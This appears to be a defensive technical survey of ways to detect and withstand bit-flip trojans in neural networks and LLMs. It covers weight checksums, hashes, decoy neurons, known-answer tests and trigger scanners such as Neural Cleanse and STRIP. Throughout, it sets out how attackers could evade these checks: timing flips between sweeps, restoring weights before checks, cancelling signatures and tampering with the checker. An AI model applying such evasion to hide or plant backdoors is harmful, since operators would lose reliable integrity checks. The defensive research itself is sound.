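Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a check for 8-bit networks that runs whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory. The defender first divides each layer into groups of weights that lie far apart in memory. A secret 16-bit key decides whether each weight counts as positive or negative in the group's sum, M. The defender then reduces the sum to two bits, called the signature:

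S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2,  S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The processor keeps the correct signatures on the chip, where the researchers assume the attacker cannot reach them. As the weights arrive, it recalculates each group's signature and compares it with the stored one.

If a group has four weights, 5, −20, 30 and 12, and the key adds the first and third and subtracts the second and fourth, the sum is 5 − (−20) + 30 − 12 = 43.

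| Bits that flip | New sum | Signature (S_A, S_B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0, 0 | Match |
| Top bit of 5 | −85 | 1, 1 | Found |
| Second-highest bit of 5 | 107 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| Top bits of 5 and −20 | −213 | 1, 0 | Found |
| Top bits of 5 and 12 | 43 | 0, 0 | Missed |

Flipping the top bit changes the sum by exactly 128, so S_B always changes. Flipping a bit worth 64 changes the signature only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. The chance is a quarter for a bit worth 32 and less than 1% for the lowest bit.

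Li and colleagues concentrated on the top bit because the attack they wanted to stop mostly flips that bit. They simulated 100 attacks of ten flips each on each of two networks. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit a top bit, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. These attacks make a network useless. Ten flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%.

A trojan has to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so its flips may look different. TBT, for example, flips whichever bits its new weight values require, including lower bits. RADAR would miss a single flip worth 32 three times out of four. If an attacker made ten such flips in separate groups, RADAR would miss all ten about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). The researchers also propose a third signature bit, which would find every flip worth 64 and half of those worth 32. OneFlip's 32-bit floating-point weights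 would need a different kind of sum.

### Hashes of the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check only a few layers but cover every bit in them. The defender reads a layer's weights in a secret order, one byte at a time, and calculates

hₙ = T(hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ),

where xₙ is the nth byte, hₙ₋₁ is the result so far and ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. T is a random table that replaces each number from 0 to 255 with a different one. The final result is the layer's 8-bit hash. The defender stores the hash and the table, 257 bytes per layer, and recalculates the hash while the model runs.

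Changing a single weight always changes the hash, because T maps different numbers to different results, so the difference carries through to the final hash. If several weights have changed, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one.

To choose which layers to check, the defender uses (p · ∂L/∂p)² to estimate how much the network's loss L would change if a weight p changed sign. A layer's score is the average of the five highest estimates among its weights. In 50 attacks on each of six networks, checking one to five layers was enough to detect every attack.

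Choosing layers this way could leave a trojan undetected. In ResNet-20, layers 1 and 7 scored highest, and most of the accuracy attacks changed weights there. TBT changes only the last layer, so a two-layer version of HASHTAG that checks layers 1 and 7 would miss it every time, despite its 100% detection rate in the published tests. HASHTAG can detect attacks with other goals, as Javaheripi and Koushanfar write, but only in the layers it checks. Adding the last layer would catch TBT and OneFlip but not ProFlip, which can change any layer. To catch ProFlip, the defender would have to hash every layer, and the overhead grows with the number of layers.

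### Weight encoding and decoys

Liu, Wen and Wang proposed weight encoding in 2020. According to *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), the defender selects the most sensitive weights and uses a secret key to turn them into a binary code. The system keeps recalculating this code and counts the bits that differ from a securely stored version. A large difference signals an attack.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report false-alarm rates of 4% to 12% for weight encoding, which is surprising because unaltered weights should produce the same code every time. However, the method they describe includes a trained classifier that decides whether bits have flipped, and a classifier can make mistakes on intact weights. Even at 4% per check, a service that checks itself every minute would raise about 58 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them.

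*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to draw attackers towards decoys called honey neurons. Many attacks look for the weights with the largest gradients, meaning those whose change would affect the loss most. A weight's gradient is the signal entering it multiplied by an error term from the next layer. If the defender raises a neuron's signal from 2 to 10, the gradients of its outgoing weights become five times as large, other things being equal, and the attacker's search tends to choose them. The defender can create honey neurons by briefly retraining the model or by adjusting it directly.

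The system calculates checksums only for the decoys' weights, about 0.5% of all weights in ResNet-34, and keeps clean copies of them in protected hardware. In an illustration with three attacks, five of the six bit flips landed on decoys, and each attack hit at least one. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, cite a 1.4% loss of accuracy and a 9.7% increase in running time for the system on CIFAR-10.

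Decoys work only against an attacker who searches for weights in the way the defender expects. OneFlip looks for a suitable bit pattern in the last layer and rejects weights whose change would harm clean accuracy, so it would not choose a decoy for its large gradients. *Crossfire* (2025) points out that NeuroPots also misses any change outside its decoys. Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can bypass NeuroPots completely.

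The figures for all four schemes come from image networks. Those for weight encoding are from Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison.

| Scheme | Network | Detection | False alarms | Storage | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | ResNet-20 | 97.5% of flips | 0% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| RADAR | ResNet-18 | 96.1% of flips | 0% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
| HASHTAG, 2 layers | ResNet-20 | 100% of attacks | 0% | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
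| HASHTAG, 5 layers | MobileNet | 100% of attacks | 0% | 1.3 KB | under 0.01% |
| Weight encoding | ResNet-20 | 96% | 12% | 47 KB | no figure |
| Weight encoding | ResNet-34 | 100% | 4% | 302 KB | no figure |
| Weight encoding | MobileNet | 100% | 6% | 26 KB | no figure |
| NeuroPots | ResNet-34 | "close-to-zero" misses | no figure | 99 KB | about 5% |

RADAR's detection rate is the share of individual flips it detected, whereas HASHTAG's is the share of attacks in which it detected at least one flip. RADAR would therefore detect nearly every ten-flip attack of the kind in its tests. HASHTAG had to check eight layers instead of two to find every flip in ResNet-20. Javaheripi and Koushanfar say HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but RADAR reads every layer, and its designers timed it on a different, simulated processor.

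RADAR and HASHTAG were tested only against attacks that destroy accuracy. NeuroPots is also meant to stop attacks that make the model misclassify one class of inputs, but neither kind of attack uses a trigger. None of the accounts of weight encoding mentions a test on a triggered trojan. A checksum works the same way whatever the attacker's purpose, so these schemes will detect a trojan whose bit flips fall on the weights and bits they cover. Their published detection rates do not show how often that would happen.

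### Checks for large language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the weights by running the model on a fixed piece of text to calculate one more token. It compares the numbers in the model's final layer with stored ones and raises an alarm if any differ. The stored reference takes up less than a kilobyte, and the check does not have to read each weight separately because the calculation already uses most of them.

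The researchers made 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models, one at a time, on an NVIDIA A100. Using a longer test text detects more flips but takes more time. The table gives the results for five of the models and the time added by running a check after every answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Model and number format | Found, 10-token test | Found, 200-token test | Extra time, 200 tokens | Found, 1,000-token test | Extra time, 1,000 tokens |
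|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 84.4% | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, 8-bit integer | 96.7% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 69.1% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, 16-bit | 67.0% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |
| QwQ 30B, 8-bit floating point | 72.3% | 95.7% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 9.2% |

The abstract claims more than 94% detection, which is true of the average over all ten models with a 200-token test, but five of the models fell below 94%. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe because they hardly changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. But a good trojan would also hardly change perplexity, because it has no effect on ordinary text. A better reason not to worry is that flipping a low bit changes a weight very little.

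LM-Fix also found every flip from two attacks that remove a model's safety training by changing 5 to 25 bits, but the team did not test it on a trojan with a trigger. It would probably miss some trojans, because the test text may not use the altered weights. TrojBits changes only the embedding rows for its trigger words, and a 200-token test uses at most 200 of BERT's roughly 30,000 rows. If the text contains no trigger word, the result will exactly match the unaltered model's, unless the model also uses the embedding table to score its output. Karamat and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker can exploit a fixed test that leaves parts of the model inactive. Changing the text regularly would help, but no short text can use the whole vocabulary.

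Requiring an exact match may also cause false alarms. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then produces slightly different results. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* reports such differences in fault-free control runs. An operator would have to run the test under identical conditions each time or accept small deviations, and accepting them would hide some flips.

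A newer scheme stores the check inside the weights, so it needs no separate table. *SANAI* (2026) describes two designs that use a secret key, and its tests include 8,774 flips at each of the eight bit positions. One design detects any single flip, but the other misses every flip of the sign bit, which changes an 8-bit weight the most. An average over random flips would hide this weakness, so detection rates should also be reported by bit position.

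### Checking the arithmetic

Several recent methods check large models' calculations, mainly to catch accidental hardware faults. They could also help against altered weights, but only if their reference values come from a trusted copy.

Suppose a layer multiplies its weights W by a list of features x to get the outputs y = Wx. If c contains the sum of each column of W, then the outputs must add up to c · x. A processor that calculates c from the weights currently in memory can discover an error in the multiplication, but altered weights pass, because the processor has multiplied the wrong numbers correctly. If c comes from the trusted copy and one weight for feature j has changed by Δu, the two sides differ by

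Δu · xⱼ.

In the OneFlip example, the flip raises a weight by 0.75. On an ordinary picture the feature is 0.1, so the difference is only 0.075, which the check might not distinguish from rounding error. With the trigger, the feature is 10 and the difference is 7.5, so the change would be easiest to detect during the attack. The example is simplified, and an attacker could defeat the check by also lowering another class's weight for the same feature by 0.75, so that the two changes cancel in the sum. Multiplying each output by a secret random number before adding them would make this cancellation hard to arrange.

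*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests this kind of check on an NVIDIA H100 by corrupting the running totals of a multiplication rather than the stored weights. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It uses the fact that an output can never exceed the length of the weight list times the length of the feature list, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This limit would rarely expose a trojan. If the two lengths are 2 and 12, the limit is 24, and the altered weight contributes only 15.

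### Checking a small share at a time

A defender who finds a complete check too expensive can spread it over many passes. Suppose each pass checks a random 1% of the weight groups, with a signature that detects any change. A single flip then has a 1% chance of discovery per pass, and the chance of finding it within n passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each pass checks a random 1% of the weight groups, the probability of finding a single flip reaches 50% after 69 passes, 95% after 299 and 99% after 459. An attack with many flips is easier to find. If 84 flips, the number in TBT's abstract, lie in 84 different groups, a single pass finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁸⁴, or about 57%.

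TBT's 84 bit flips all fall on one page of memory. If the defender uses memory pages as groups, the flips are all in one group and the chance of detecting them per pass drops back to 1%. Groups made of scattered weights, like RADAR's, avoid this.

A fixed sweep, which checks the first 1% of groups, then the next, and so on, finds any lasting change within 100 passes and takes about 50 on average. It is better than random sampling against an attacker who does not know the schedule. An attacker who does know it can alter a group just after the sweep has checked it, and the change will go undetected for almost 100 passes. The defender can prevent this by checking the groups in a new secret order in every sweep. A change may then go undetected for up to 199 passes, if its group comes first in one sweep and last in the next, but the attacker cannot time the change to make this happen.

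At one pass per second, a fixed sweep takes 100 seconds. That would be fast enough to catch a trojan that has to work for weeks, but not one that only needs to influence a single decision.

### What a complete check costs

A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 140 gigabytes. Suppose the hardware reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, a speed in the range of data-centre graphics processors. Reading all the weights once then takes at least

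140 / 3,350 ≈ 0.042 seconds.

If the model is split between two cards that each read at this speed, both can check their halves at the same time, in about 21 milliseconds. These are minimum times, because calculating the checksum or hash may take longer than reading the data.

| Time between complete checks | Share of reading time the checks use |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.42% |
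| 1 minute | 0.07% |

A language model generating text for one user normally reads nearly all its weights for each new token. Reading them all once more to check them after a 200-token answer adds only about 0.5% to the total reading. A service that processes many requests together shares each reading of the weights across the group, and one check can cover all the answers.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that large language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, and that checksums add to this load. It also warns that programmers would have to build the checks into many separate pieces of GPU code. Its solution protects only selected layers. This restores most of the accuracy lost to accidental faults, but a trojan attacker could choose one of the other layers.

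The time needed also depends on where the hash is calculated. A program on the main processor that hashes the weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds instead of 42 milliseconds, and it must first copy the weights from the graphics card. Karamat and colleagues call a full comparison with a clean copy often infeasible for large models because storage and networks are too slow to move that much data. A hash avoids most of this data transfer because the defender can calculate it where the weights are and compare 32 bytes.

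More detailed signatures need more memory. With RADAR's two bits for every 512 weights, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need about 34 megabytes of reference data, and protected memory on a chip is scarce. HASHTAG's hash is hard to speed up on large models because each step needs the result of the previous one. A graphics processor could work on many weights of a layer at once only if the defender split the layer into blocks and hashed each one separately.

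### The gap between checks

In the OneFlip paper, Li and colleagues argue that operators usually check a model's integrity periodically, so an attacker can flip a bit between two checks. They add that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth, but they don't measure this overhead or the interval between checks.

A flipped bit in a weight normally stays flipped until the model is reloaded, so the next complete check will find it, and the attacker can use the trojan only until then. If a service answers 100 requests per second and checks all its weights every minute, up to 6,000 answers could come from the altered model. If it checks every second, the number falls to 100, but the checks take up about 4% of reading time on the figures above. Frequent checks greatly limit an attacker who needs the trojan to work thousands of times, but they give little protection if one false answer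 is enough, for instance to get a fraudulent payment approved.

Operators should set the interval between checks according to how much harm the trojan could do in that time, not how long the whole attack takes. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that longer intervals are safe because Rowhammer takes about 30 hours per memory bank on a graphics processor, but much of that time goes into finding a vulnerable cell, which the attacker can do in advance. Tol and colleagues needed about 400 milliseconds for a row they had already mapped. Another attack, which Liu and colleagues cite, used 13 bit flips to reduce a network to random guessing within 66 seconds.

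An operator can remove most of the gap by withholding each answer until a check has succeeded, as LM-Fix does. This suits a payment decision better than a chat service that shows words as the model produces them. Where waiting is impractical, the operator can record the answers given since the last successful check. If a check succeeds at 12:00 and the next fails at 12:01, only the answers from that minute need review.

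### Changes that disappear before the check

Withholding the answer does not help if the attacker restores the weight before the check. An attacker with write access to the model's memory can change one weight, send the triggered input and put the old value back. If the change lasts a tenth of a second and the defender makes one very quick check at a random moment each minute, the chance of catching it is about 1 in 600. If the attacker knows when the checks will happen, the chance is zero. Restoring the weight is much harder with Rowhammer, because a given memory cell normally flips in only one direction, so repeating the attack on it does not restore the old value.

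RADAR checks the weights as the processor fetches them for the calculation, so it checks the same values the model uses, and an attacker can't change them in between. A separate check has to read the weights through the same addresses as the model, or it will miss *Deep-TROJ*, which leaves the original weights intact. Neither approach covers faults outside the weights, such as those CacheTrap causes in the key-value cache.

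A proposed check for that cache has the same timing problem. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, the main processor verifies a block when it schedules the work, so a fault that occurs after this check but before the graphics processor reads the block goes unnoticed. Hashing the block on the graphics processor would narrow this gap. In April 2026, the researchers offered a patch to the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The developers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

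### Tampering with the checker

The reference values need the same protection from tampering as the hash of a model file. A secret key helps because the attacker then does not know which reference values would match the altered weights, but the signature must also be long enough to resist guessing. A 2-bit signature has only four possible values and an 8-bit hash has 256, whereas a 128-bit keyed code would be practically impossible to guess.

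Rowhammer is less suited to tampering with the reference values. A random flip there causes a false alarm, and the attacker would need exact flips in both the weights and the reference values. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that their reference data, at less than 5 kilobytes, is too small a target even in ordinary memory.

Secrecy also matters for the grouping and order. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds flips designed to cancel out in RADAR's sums, detection fell sharply with ordinary groups but stayed at about its usual level with secret, scattered ones. An attacker who knew HASHTAG's table and reading order could test combinations of changes on a copy of the model, and would need about 256 attempts to find one that leaves the hash unchanged. The order must also be hard to guess, but the weights of an image-processing layer typically have four dimensions, which can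 be arranged in only 24 ways.

The attacker can also target the checking program. One flipped bit in its code might make it treat a mismatch as a match. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a common mathematics library, one at a time. 85 of the reversals lowered an image network's accuracy, and 148 caused crashes or timeouts. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) shows that attacks on code can ruin a compiled model with 1.4 flips on average, and that weight encoding and NeuroPots cannot detect them because the weights do not change. *BitShield* presents the first defence for compiled models, which uses a checksum to protect part of its own code, but Yan and colleagues write that the defence does not work for quantised models.

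An attacker who controls the operating system can defeat a checking program in a simpler way. If the trojan is one altered weight, the attacker can save the original value and return it whenever the program reads that weight. Sending the program a new random key for each check does not help, because the program will still compute the correct answer from the original value. Setting a deadline for the answer does not help either, because substituting one number takes almost no time. Against this attacker, the checker needs its own protected hardware and a way to read the model's memory that the operating system cannot intercept.

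## Can the trojan be caught from the model's behaviour?

A defender can also look for a trojan by testing how the model behaves. Some of these tests require no access to the model's stored weights, and others require no trusted copy. The best-known methods date from 2019 and target training-time backdoors. They can work on a deployment-stage trojan only if the defender runs them on the altered model while the alteration is still there.

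### Reconstructing the trigger

The method that Wang, Yao and colleagues presented in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) tries to reconstruct a trigger the defender has never seen. A backdoor gives every input a shortcut to the attacker's class, so a small pattern should be enough to move any picture there. For each class t, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

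over a set of clean images x. The loss ℓ is low when the network assigns the altered images to class t, and |m| measures how much of the picture the pattern replaces. The researchers adjust λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. OneFlip's attacker blends a pattern into the picture in the same way, but searches for one that raises a single feature.

The defender then checks whether one class has a much smaller pattern than the others. Each class gets an anomaly index, which is the distance of its pattern's size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. An index above 2 for a pattern smaller than the median counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose ten classes have patterns of sizes 14, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 75, 78 and 85. The median is 71 and the median distance from it is 6, so the smallest pattern has an index of 57 / 8.9, or about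 6.4.

The index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks tested and below 2 for the matching clean networks. The method wrongly marked 23 classes in a network that recognises 1,283 faces. Scanning that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early. A full scan of the most complex networks could take 17 days.

The reconstructed pattern does not have to match the attacker's trigger. In two of the six networks, it was in a different part of the picture from the trigger and was six to eleven times smaller. This should also help against deployment-stage trojans, because any pattern that strongly raises the right feature can activate the trojan through an altered weight.

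However, clean classes can also have small patterns. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a pattern that worked almost perfectly for a class without a backdoor, and a CIFAR-10 pattern for "airplane" that looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck before it finds the real shortcut. Researchers still use the method as a standard test, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image encoders.

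A more recent result suggests the method fails on 8-bit networks, which many bit-flip trojans target. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted training-time backdoors in two ResNet-18 networks and scanned them in three number formats.

| Images | Number format | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit floating point | 90.8% | 99.8% | Found |
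| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit integer | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit, simulated | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit floating point | 96.0% | 99.4% | Found |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit integer | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit, simulated | 95.6% | 99.3% | Found |

In the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, the patterns for all ten classes had exactly the same size, 27.9. This suggests that the search failed. If it received no usable gradient from the network, only the penalty on pattern size would have shaped the patterns, and that penalty is the same for every class. The 4-bit test supports this explanation. The researchers rounded the weights to 4-bit values but calculated with ordinary floating-point numbers, and the scan found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 network, but rounding had already ruined that network's accuracy.

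A defender can probably avoid the problem by converting the 8-bit weights to floating-point numbers with the same values and scanning the result. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning the model before quantising it, but this early scan cannot catch a trojan that appears after deployment.

### Scanning at the wrong time, or the wrong copy

A scan before deployment examines a model that has no trojan yet, so even a perfect method would find nothing. An attacker who takes part in training can also prepare the model for this scan. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, for example, the released model behaves normally and passes detection tests until the attacker flips the bit.

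A later scan can also miss the trojan if the auditor loads the model file from disk, because the new copy has the correct weights while the altered copy keeps serving customers from memory. Roy and colleagues make this argument about the detectors Neural Cleanse, STRIP and PSBD. It does not hold for STRIP when operators use it as intended, because STRIP then tests each input on the running model.

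To scan the right copy, the operator has to save the weights from the running service's memory. An operator who also has a trusted copy can instead compare the two, which takes minutes at most and finds every flipped bit. A scan that takes hours is worthwhile mainly when there is no trusted copy, or when the trusted copy might contain a training-time backdoor.

### Scanning the altered model

In the supplement to the SOLEFLIP paper, Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on networks that contained their one-bit trojan. For each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, they show the pattern it reconstructed for the attacker's class next to those for five clean classes. The patterns look alike, and they conclude that Neural Cleanse cannot reliably detect the trojan.

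The pictures are weak evidence, because Neural Cleanse flags a class by the size of its pattern, not its appearance. The supplement gives no sizes or anomaly index, and it shows only one target class per dataset. The conclusion is still plausible, because Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, and a faint pattern spread over the whole image may offer no shortcut smaller than those that clean classes already have. The square triggers of TBT, ProFlip and ROBBIN might be easier to find, but the SOLEFLIP test does not cover them.

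The scan would be more sensitive if the operator ran it on both the live weights and a freshly loaded copy. Suppose the ten classes in the earlier example started with pattern sizes between 60 and 85, and a bit flip reduced one class's pattern size from 80 to 55. Its anomaly index would be only 1.8, below the threshold. But the reloaded copy would still give about 80 for that class, and a drop of almost a third in one class out of ten would be suspicious. The search is partly random, so the operator would have to repeat it to learn how much the sizes normally vary.

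Roy and colleagues did not test whether live monitoring would detect ROBBIN. They mention as a possible weakness that their attack limits the loss of overall accuracy but not the loss in any one class. ROBBIN lowered the 8-bit ResNet-20's clean accuracy by about five points. If the whole loss fell on one of the ten classes, that class's accuracy would drop by about 50 points, so an operator should measure accuracy class by class.

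### Replaying known answers

In a known-answer test, the operator records a trusted copy's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and later checks whether the running model gives the same outputs for those inputs. This is more sensitive than measuring accuracy again on new images, where a change of 0.16 percentage points could easily be chance. When the inputs are the same, even one changed label needs an explanation.

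The share of labels that changed is at least as large as the drop in clean accuracy. From this, a test on randomly chosen images has roughly the following chance of including at least one changed label.

| Attack | Loss of clean accuracy | Chance with 100 images | Chance with 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 points | 1% | 5% |
| OneFlip, traffic signs | 0.16 points | 15% | 55% |
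| Don't Knock, 8-bit ResNet-20 | 2.74 points | 94% | over 99.9% |
| ROBBIN, 8-bit ResNet-20 | 5.3 points | over 99% | over 99.9% |

Comparing labels would expose most trojans that researchers have created through physical memory faults, but could easily miss the best ones made in software. In OneFlip's worked example, the flip adds only 0.075 to the target class's score on an ordinary picture, while the highest-scoring class has 12, so the label stays the same.

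The scores themselves reveal more. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers around 12 are only about 0.000001 apart, so rounding differences between two runs should normally stay far below the difference of 0.075, even after many additions. In the coarser of the two common 16-bit formats, neighbouring numbers around 12 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding could hide the change. Networks that add their products as whole numbers avoid this problem, because the order of addition does not affect the sum.

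The operator can measure normal variation by running the inputs many times on an unaltered copy, with the same hardware, software and batch size, and set the alarm threshold just above that variation. This works only if the deployed model returns its full scores. If it returns only labels, the operator can choose images on which the two highest scores nearly tie, because a small change is more likely to alter those labels.

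Even with exact scores, a defender cannot detect a changed weight if the feature it multiplies is zero in every test picture, because multiplying zero by 0.75 or 1.5 gives the same result. For the last layer, the defender could solve this by using the attacker's method to prepare a separate picture to raise each feature. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 512 such pictures would cover all 5,120 last-layer weights. If one of them raised the altered weight's feature to 10, the target's score would change by 7.5 instead of 0.075.

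Language models need similar coverage, because a short test text like LM-Fix's can miss changes to the embedding rows of rare words. For BERT, 60 texts of 500 tokens each could include the whole vocabulary. Models with larger vocabularies would need more text, but still a manageable amount.

### Watching for answers that stay too stable

Input filtering is the only defence in this section that acts on the trigger. The method in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives by blending the picture with several random clean pictures and running the network on each blend. A blend of a dog and a ship should confuse a normal network. If the dog picture contains a strong trigger, the network may predict the attacker's class with high confidence whatever the other picture shows.

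The confusion is measurable as entropy. If the network assigns probability yᵢ to class i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ.

The entropy of the network's prediction is 0 bits when the network is certain, 1 when two classes are equally likely, and about 3.3 when ten are. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the input if the average falls below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures, by choosing what share of them the filter may wrongly flag.

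With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, the filter caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each of its CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests, but missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a square trigger. It also worked against large triggers, which can evade Neural Cleanse. When the trigger was 90% transparent, the filter missed 0.10% of triggered inputs while flagging 0.5% of clean ones.

These tests used training-time backdoors with triggers that worked on any picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can fail if the trigger works only on pictures from certain classes. False alarms are also a practical problem, since at a rate of 1%, a service that answers 100 requests per second would wrongly flag about one every second. With ten blends per picture, STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond calculation, which more than doubled the time per answer.

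Pandey and Ye report that STRIP detected neither of their backdoors, even at full precision. But their published protocol gives every defence clean images, and STRIP can only detect a triggered input if it receives one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well STRIP would work as a filter.

Costales and colleagues tested STRIP against a trojan designed for insertion into a running model's memory. In the basic attack on a handwritten-digit network, triggered pictures had an entropy close to zero, so STRIP would have flagged them. They then acted as an adaptive attacker, choosing altered weights that gave clean and triggered pictures almost the same entropy. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.97% to 95.16% and clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36%, but STRIP could no longer tell triggered pictures from clean ones.

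That attacker could change thousands of weights. An attacker who can change only one bit has much less control over the network's answers, though they can still adapt the trigger. The Costales experiment also tested only one small network and one trigger, so it shows that evasion is possible but not that it is easy for a Rowhammer attacker.

### Unusual activations

A monitor can also look at activations inside the network. Wang and colleagues examined the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to each backdoor. On average, these units' activation was about 4 to 12 times as high on pictures with the attacker's trigger as on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues' filter needs a reconstructed trigger to identify which units to watch, so it depends on a successful scan.

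An operator could avoid this by recording the normal range of every feature with a trusted copy and flagging any input that pushes a feature above its range. This seems to suit OneFlip, whose trigger has to produce an unusually high feature value. But when there are many features, the limits have to be loose because false alarms add up. If each of 512 features exceeds its limit on one clean picture in 100,000, up to 0.5% of clean pictures will still cause a false alarm.

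The OneFlip experiments did not test such a monitor. Roy and colleagues also leave open whether activation clustering, which sorts inputs of the same class into two groups by their features, would detect ROBBIN. Activation clustering is usually used to find poisoned examples in training data. A deployment-stage trojan leaves none there, so the operator would have to apply the method to live inputs.

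### Would stealthier triggers get through?

Li and colleagues concede in the OneFlip paper that filtering during use "may pose a challenge" to their attack, but they argue that an attacker could combine OneFlip with very stealthy triggers designed by other researchers. They did not test this combination or run OneFlip against any filter.

In OneFlip's experiments, a fainter trigger raised the chosen feature less and left fewer usable pairs of weight and trigger, which gives some reason to doubt that a stealthy trigger would work. A stealthy trigger from a training-time backdoor may also not transfer, because the backdoored network learned to respond to it from thousands of examples, while OneFlip's trigger has to work through one altered weight.

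STRIP's result with the 90% transparent trigger shows that a filter may easily detect a trigger that people cannot see. But faint triggers could evade STRIP because they are fragile. Bai and colleagues' hidden trigger failed most of the time when they halved its noise limit. Blending the picture equally with another also halves the noise, so the trigger might stop working in the blends. The network's answers would then vary as they do for a clean picture. Only a test could show which effect is stronger.

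Some triggers cannot be filtered out. The attack on shopping agents, for example, uses ordinary words such as "sneakers", which the service has to accept from its customers.

### Asking a clean copy

A defender with a trusted copy of the weights can test the running model by loading that copy on a second machine, sending the same live inputs to both models and comparing the answers. Unlike a known-answer test, this comparison includes the trigger whenever the attacker uses it. OneFlip's trigger rarely worked on the unaltered traffic-sign network, so the two models would disagree on about 95% of triggered pictures.

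Comparing the answers of two copies of the model takes one extra run per input, whereas STRIP needed about ten on traffic signs. It also raises fewer false alarms, because two intact copies should nearly always agree. An operator who cannot check every input could compare answers on a random 1% of requests. If an attacker sent 100 triggered pictures, this would have about a 61% chance of revealing at least one disagreement, but a single fraudulent request would usually go unnoticed. For high-value decisions, the operator can check every input and wait for both answers.

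The comparison is much less sensitive when the trigger also works on the original network, as Bai and colleagues' trigger usually did on CIFAR-10, because both copies would usually give the same wrong answer. The operator would then need an input filter or an original network that resists the trigger.

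## Can a model be made to withstand or recover from altered weights?

A developer can build a model so that one altered weight affects its answers less, or so that an attacker finds it harder to alter the right weight. These designs make an attack harder but not impossible, and some that work well against attacks that aim to reduce accuracy are much less effective against trojans. If the weights have already changed, the operator can switch off the damaged part of the model or reload the correct weights.

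### Binary weights

He et al. (2020) proposed training networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1. Flipping a bit can then change a weight's sign but not its magnitude, whereas a single flip can turn an 8-bit weight of 5 into −123. According to *Aegis*, ruining such a network's accuracy takes 40 to 300 times as many flips. *RA-BNN* (2021) also restricts the values that pass between layers to −1 and +1, and adds channels to recover some of the lost accuracy. Its ImageNet network still classified about 37% of images correctly after 5,000 flips.

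Binary weights give much weaker results against trojans. In the *Aegis* tests, TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary network but only 50 on a binary one for a similar success rate. One possible reason is that changing an 8-bit weight to an unrelated value takes about four flips on average, while changing a binary weight takes at most one.

*Aegis* concludes that binary weights make a model more vulnerable to targeted attacks, but its figures are mixed. With at most 50 bit flips, TBT did better on the binary network than on the undefended one in five of eight combinations of network and image dataset, and worse in the other three. *T-BFA* (2020), an attack that redirects inputs to a wrong class without a trigger, needed about five times as many flips on a binary network but still succeeded more than 97% of the time.

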